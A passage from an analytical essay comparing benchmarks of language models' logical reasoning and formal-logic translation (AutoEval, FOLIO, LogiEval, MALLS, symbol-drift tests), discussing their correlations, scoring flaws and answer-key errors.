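Karia and colleagues also report correlations, matching each benchmark with AutoEval expressions of roughly similar complexity. The values below come from the scores in their tables. A correlation of 1 means the scores lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

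| Benchmark | AutoEval expressions used | Models | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO, reasoning in English | First-order, up to 6 operators | 16 | 0.80 |
| FOLIO, reasoning with formulas | First-order, up to 6 operators | 16 | 0.84 |
| FOLIO, translating English into formulas | First-order, up to 6 operators | 16 | 0.84 |
| LogiEval, propositional | Propositional, up to 30 operators | 16 | 0.78 |
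| LogiEval, first-order | First-order, up to 30 operators | 16 | 0.62 |
| HumanEval (programming) | Regular expressions, tree depth up to 7 | 16 | 0.75 |
| Big-Bench Hard (varied difficult tasks) | First-order, up to 6 operators | 15 | 0.72 |

The Big-Bench Hard figure is the least reliable because Karia and colleagues collected those scores from different publications. In their list, Llama 3.1 8B scores 63 and the much larger Llama 3 70B scores 50, which probably reflects differences in scoring more than differences between the models.

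They attribute the weaker result for first-order LogiEval to its easy questions and to the excess of "yes" answers described earlier. Their counts of right and wrong answers allow a test of the second explanation. Giving equal weight to the "yes" and "no" questions raises the correlation from 0.62 to about 0.74, so the imbalance did lower it. But the propositional questions are about as unbalanced (about 75% "yes", compared with 76%), and the same correction raises their correlation from 0.78 to about 0.88. The imbalance therefore doesn't explain why the first-order correlation is lower.

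### Would another benchmark predict as well?

The models in this comparison range from a one-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, and the stronger ones do better at almost everything, so nearly any two sensible benchmarks will correlate across them. In the same way, shoe size correlates with reading scores in a school because older children have bigger feet and read better.

If AutoEval measures something special about logic, it should predict FOLIO scores better than a programming test such as HumanEval does. Across the same 16 models, the correlation with scores on FOLIO's English questions is about 0.90 for HumanEval and 0.80 for AutoEval. HumanEval puts 87% of the model pairs in the right order, and AutoEval 89%. The programming test is therefore about as good a guide to logical reasoning as AutoEval's round trip.

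We can't tell from these 16 models whether AutoEval helps predict FOLIO scores once we know a model's HumanEval score. The partial correlation estimates how closely AutoEval and FOLIO scores would be related among models that were equally good at HumanEval. It is about 0.3, or 0.4 if we use ranks instead of scores, and neither value is distinguishable from zero with so few models. Besides general ability, HumanEval measures skill at turning English into a formal language, so controlling for it may remove part of the skill that AutoEval is supposed to measure.

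Another approach is to compare models of similar strength, such as the six with seven to nine billion parameters. Among these, AutoEval's correlation is 0.81 with FOLIO's English questions, 0.24 with propositional LogiEval and −0.16 with HumanEval. The high correlation with FOLIO would be expected if AutoEval had a specific link to logical reasoning, but six models are far too few to establish one. With a sample that small, a correlation has to reach about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual threshold.

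The most direct test is to improve one skill and see whether the other improves too. Rabern and colleagues came close to this when they trained the small Llama model to translate. Its translation became very good, but its inference barely improved. The training covered only one direction of the round trip and one small model. Still, the result is stronger evidence about cause than a correlation between different models.

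General ability can't explain everything in the comparison. Karia and colleagues also grouped FOLIO's premises by operator count. Accuracy at translating the premises into formulas fell as the count rose, much as AutoEval scores did. People wrote those premises, so operator count is a useful measure of difficulty for ordinary sentences too, at least short ones.

The models in all these comparisons date from 2024 or earlier. In slides for a 2025 workshop, Karia and colleagues report that newer models, including GPT-5, do better on the round trip but still have considerable room to improve. GPT-4o already scored 92% on HumanEval, so that benchmark can barely separate stronger models. The old correlation with it may not hold for them.

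### Translation with the symbols supplied

Even if AutoEval ranks models correctly, its low scores could wrongly suggest that models are bad at translating ordinary sentences. Brunello, Geatti and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* that models are good at translating natural language into first-order logic. They argue that earlier tests hid this by combining the job of choosing symbols and defining what each stands for with the job of writing a formula that uses them.

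They supply the symbols and test only the second job. For example, the model receives the sentence "Tom likes every cat that is red" and a glossary with entries for *like*, *cat* and *red*, along with some that it doesn't need, such as *dog* and *own*. The right answer is

∀x ((cat(x) ∧ red(x)) → like(Tom, x)).

There are three tasks:

1. *Translation.* The model writes a formula, and Z3 checks whether it is equivalent to the reference.
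2. *Most similar.* The model picks the formula closest in meaning to the sentence from up to nine candidates. The wrong ones differ from the right one by a single edit, such as "or" for "and" or "some" for "every".
3. *Ranking.* The model orders seven formulas by closeness to the sentence. The reference and an equivalent formula must take the top two places, and two versions of its negation the bottom two.

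A program generates the candidates for the last two tasks, so a model can't succeed by remembering a published answer. Random guessing would succeed about one time in nine on the second task and one time in 210 on the third.

The sentences come from 159 Stanford logic exercises that were never public and 1,565 premises from FOLIO. The table gives average success rates over five runs, in percent, with the Stanford result first in each cell. The last two rows show the versions of the tasks that use formulas. In other versions, a program turned the formulas into English.

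| Task | GPT-4o-mini | o3-mini | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 84 / 73 | 94 / 80 | 84 / 72 | 85 / 74 |
| Most similar | 88 / 89 | 100 / 95 | 96 / 92 | 98 / 94 |
| Ranking | 32 / 44 | 89 / 82 | 46 / 57 | 57 / 66 |

Errors in the answer key partly explain the lower translation scores on FOLIO. Brunello and colleagues examined 302 sentences on which both OpenAI models failed in every run, and found that the reference formula was wrong for 93 of them. For example, FOLIO's reference formula for "Some musicians love music" is ∃x (Musician(x) → Love(x, music)), which is true if anything exists that isn't a musician. o3-mini correctly used "and" instead of the arrow. If o3-mini translated all 93 sentences correctly, its score on FOLIO would be about 86% with a corrected answer key.

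They conclude that chat models, and o3-mini in particular, have a real grasp of the logic of sentences. Embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so programs can compare meanings, did much worse. The best picked the right formula for only 55% of the Stanford sentences.

The ranking scores are harder to interpret, because "least similar" is disputable. The negation of "every cat is red" is "some cat is not red", which should be ranked last under the test's scoring. But one of the single edits gives "no cat is red", which many people would consider further from the original. Some of the low scores may therefore come from a reasonable disagreement about similarity.

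These results conflict with AutoEval's less than they seem to. AutoEval also gives the model its symbols, so neither test measures whether the model can choose them. The tests differ mainly in the length of the expressions and the number of translations. On first-order formulas about as long as FOLIO's premises, GPT-4o-mini passed 56% of AutoEval's round trips. Each round trip takes two translations, so if each translation were independently right 75% of the time, about 56% of round trips would have no errors. That 75% is close to the 73% that Brunello and colleagues measured for one translation.

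However, the test conditions matter a great deal. When Karia and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini translate FOLIO's premises, it scored only 40%. They gave it the names of the predicates but did not explain what the predicates meant or let it reason before answering.

### How FOLIO and MALLS score translations

Part of the disagreement about how well models translate comes from the scoring. Brunello and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored about 52% under FOLIO's method without worked examples, and about 80% on MALLS, a set of 28,000 sentences and formulas that GPT-4 itself generated.

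FOLIO's method has the model translate a whole story, then checks whether the conclusion follows as it should. The score is the same whether the model mistranslates one sentence or all of them. If a story has five premises and a conclusion, and a model translates each sentence correctly 90% of the time, it gets all six right only 53% of the time. A score of 52% could therefore come from a model that translates individual sentences quite well.

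MALLS compares each formula with a reference, but in a way that loses the logic. Consider these two translations of "Every country located in the EU is an EU country":

∀x (Country(x) ∧ InEU(x) → EUCountry(x))

∀x (CountryInEU(x) → EUCountry(x))

Both formulas are reasonable translations. The MALLS score pairs up predicates with similar names, treats each as a simple letter and counts the truth-table rows on which the formulas agree. These two formulas agree on seven rows out of eight, so a correct translation gets 87.5%. The score also ignores quantifiers. If a model changed "every" to "some" in the first formula, it would still get 100%.

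The 1,000 formulas that people checked for the MALLS test set have problems too. Under the annotators' guidelines, ∃x (Turtle(x) → Shell(x) ∧ CanSwim(x)) is an acceptable translation of "A turtle has a shell and can swim". That formula is true in any world that contains something other than a turtle.

Brunello and colleagues applied the MALLS score to their own models' translations. Every model averaged at least 91%, including GPT-4o-mini on FOLIO, where only 73% of its formulas were equivalent to the reference. The correlation between the MALLS score and Z3's results was only 0.44 to 0.64. So a mediocre translator can get a high MALLS score, and FOLIO's method can underrate a good one.

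### The same content in different words

Models may translate well when given the symbols but still fail when they have to choose them. Li, Cheng and colleagues tested this in *Are LLMs Stable Formal Logic Translators in Logical Reasoning* (first posted in June 2025), using problems from five collections and varying the wording of repeated ideas. For example, a text that always said "student" might now say "the pupil" in one place. The model translated the whole problem into a formal language, and a solver worked out the answer.

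The table gives average accuracy, in percent, over six combinations of problems and solvers.

| Model | Original wording | Varied wording | Varied wording, with a table of concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 72 | 37 | 56 |
| GPT-4 | 88 | 57 | 81 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 86 | 49 | 80 |

The models often gave "student" and "the pupil" different symbols. A solver treats Student(x) and Pupil(x) as unrelated, so a chain of reasoning that needs them to mean the same thing fails. Li and colleagues call this *symbol drift*. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4, replacing a name with a pronoun or an indirect description lowered accuracy the most, by about 27 points on average. Changing the sentence structure, such as from active to passive, lowered it by only about 11.

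Telling the models to use consistent symbols and giving them examples made little difference. They did much better when they had to build a table while translating, listing all the expressions for each concept next to a single symbol. The table recovered most of the loss for GPT-4 and DeepSeek V3, so these models could usually recognize that two expressions meant the same thing when they had to check.

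Some of the loss may reflect caution about meaning, since near-synonyms aren't logically equivalent and a strict translator could defend using separate symbols for "student" and "pupil". But the people Li and colleagues recruited answered at least 94% of the questions correctly in either wording, so the changes didn't make the problems much harder for people.

AutoEval can't detect symbol drift when its prompts require the model to repeat the names of the propositions. A model could get a perfect round-trip score and still fail to preserve the validity of most arguments that use two words for the same thing.

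### What random formulas leave out

To formalize a real text, someone has to decide what to represent as well as choose symbols for it. Suppose a lease says that the tenant must keep the garden reasonably tidy. A single proposition for "the garden is tidy" might be enough for one purpose, while another might need predicates for the lawn, the hedge and the date of the last inspection. An equivalence checker can't determine which is right, because that depends on the question the landlord wants to answer.

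"Reasonably", "excessive" and "night" are vague. A court might interpret them in light of local custom, but a predicate such as Excessive(x) names the concept without defining it. Applying the lease also requires background knowledge. A reader knows that drums are loud and that 3 a.m. is at night, but a solver needs both facts as premises to apply the lease to a tenant who plays the drums at 3 a.m. Even a translation that perfectly preserves the lease's meaning doesn't show whether the tenant actually played the drums.

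AutoEval's formulas involve none of this, because the generator has already chosen the propositions, each proposition is either true or false, and the original formula contains everything the answer needs to preserve.

### How much a failure shows

Defenders of the round trip can reply that this makes its failures more informative. If a model can't preserve ¬p∧(q∨r) when it has every symbol and nothing is vague, it's unlikely to do better with a lease that has the same structure and other difficulties too. Failing the test would therefore be a reason to doubt that a model can handle leases, even though passing wouldn't be enough to show that it can.

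This is a good argument when the real task is also translation and its sentences are about as complex as the formulas the model failed on. Karia and colleagues point out that formal specifications often have hundreds of operators, so poor results at 20 operators are a serious warning for that use, but they matter much less for a lease whose sentences have three or four.

Readers can also use what they know about a subject to interpret ordinary sentences, which they can't do with random formulas. In "You can't bring dogs or smoke", a reader who knows about such rules understands that both things are forbidden, even if the grammar allows another reading. If p and q replace dogs and smoking, the reader has only the structure to go on. Models might therefore avoid some of the errors they make on random formulas when a text is about familiar things.

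The argument is weakest in the step from translation to reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B passed only 9% of round trips on short first-order formulas but answered 59% of FOLIO's English questions correctly. Always answering "true" would have scored about 39%. A model can evidently draw many correct conclusions from English while usually failing to translate a formula into English and back. An employer who needs formal specifications could reasonably reject Llama 3.1 8B on its round-trip score alone, but would have to test it on leases to find out how well it reasons about them.
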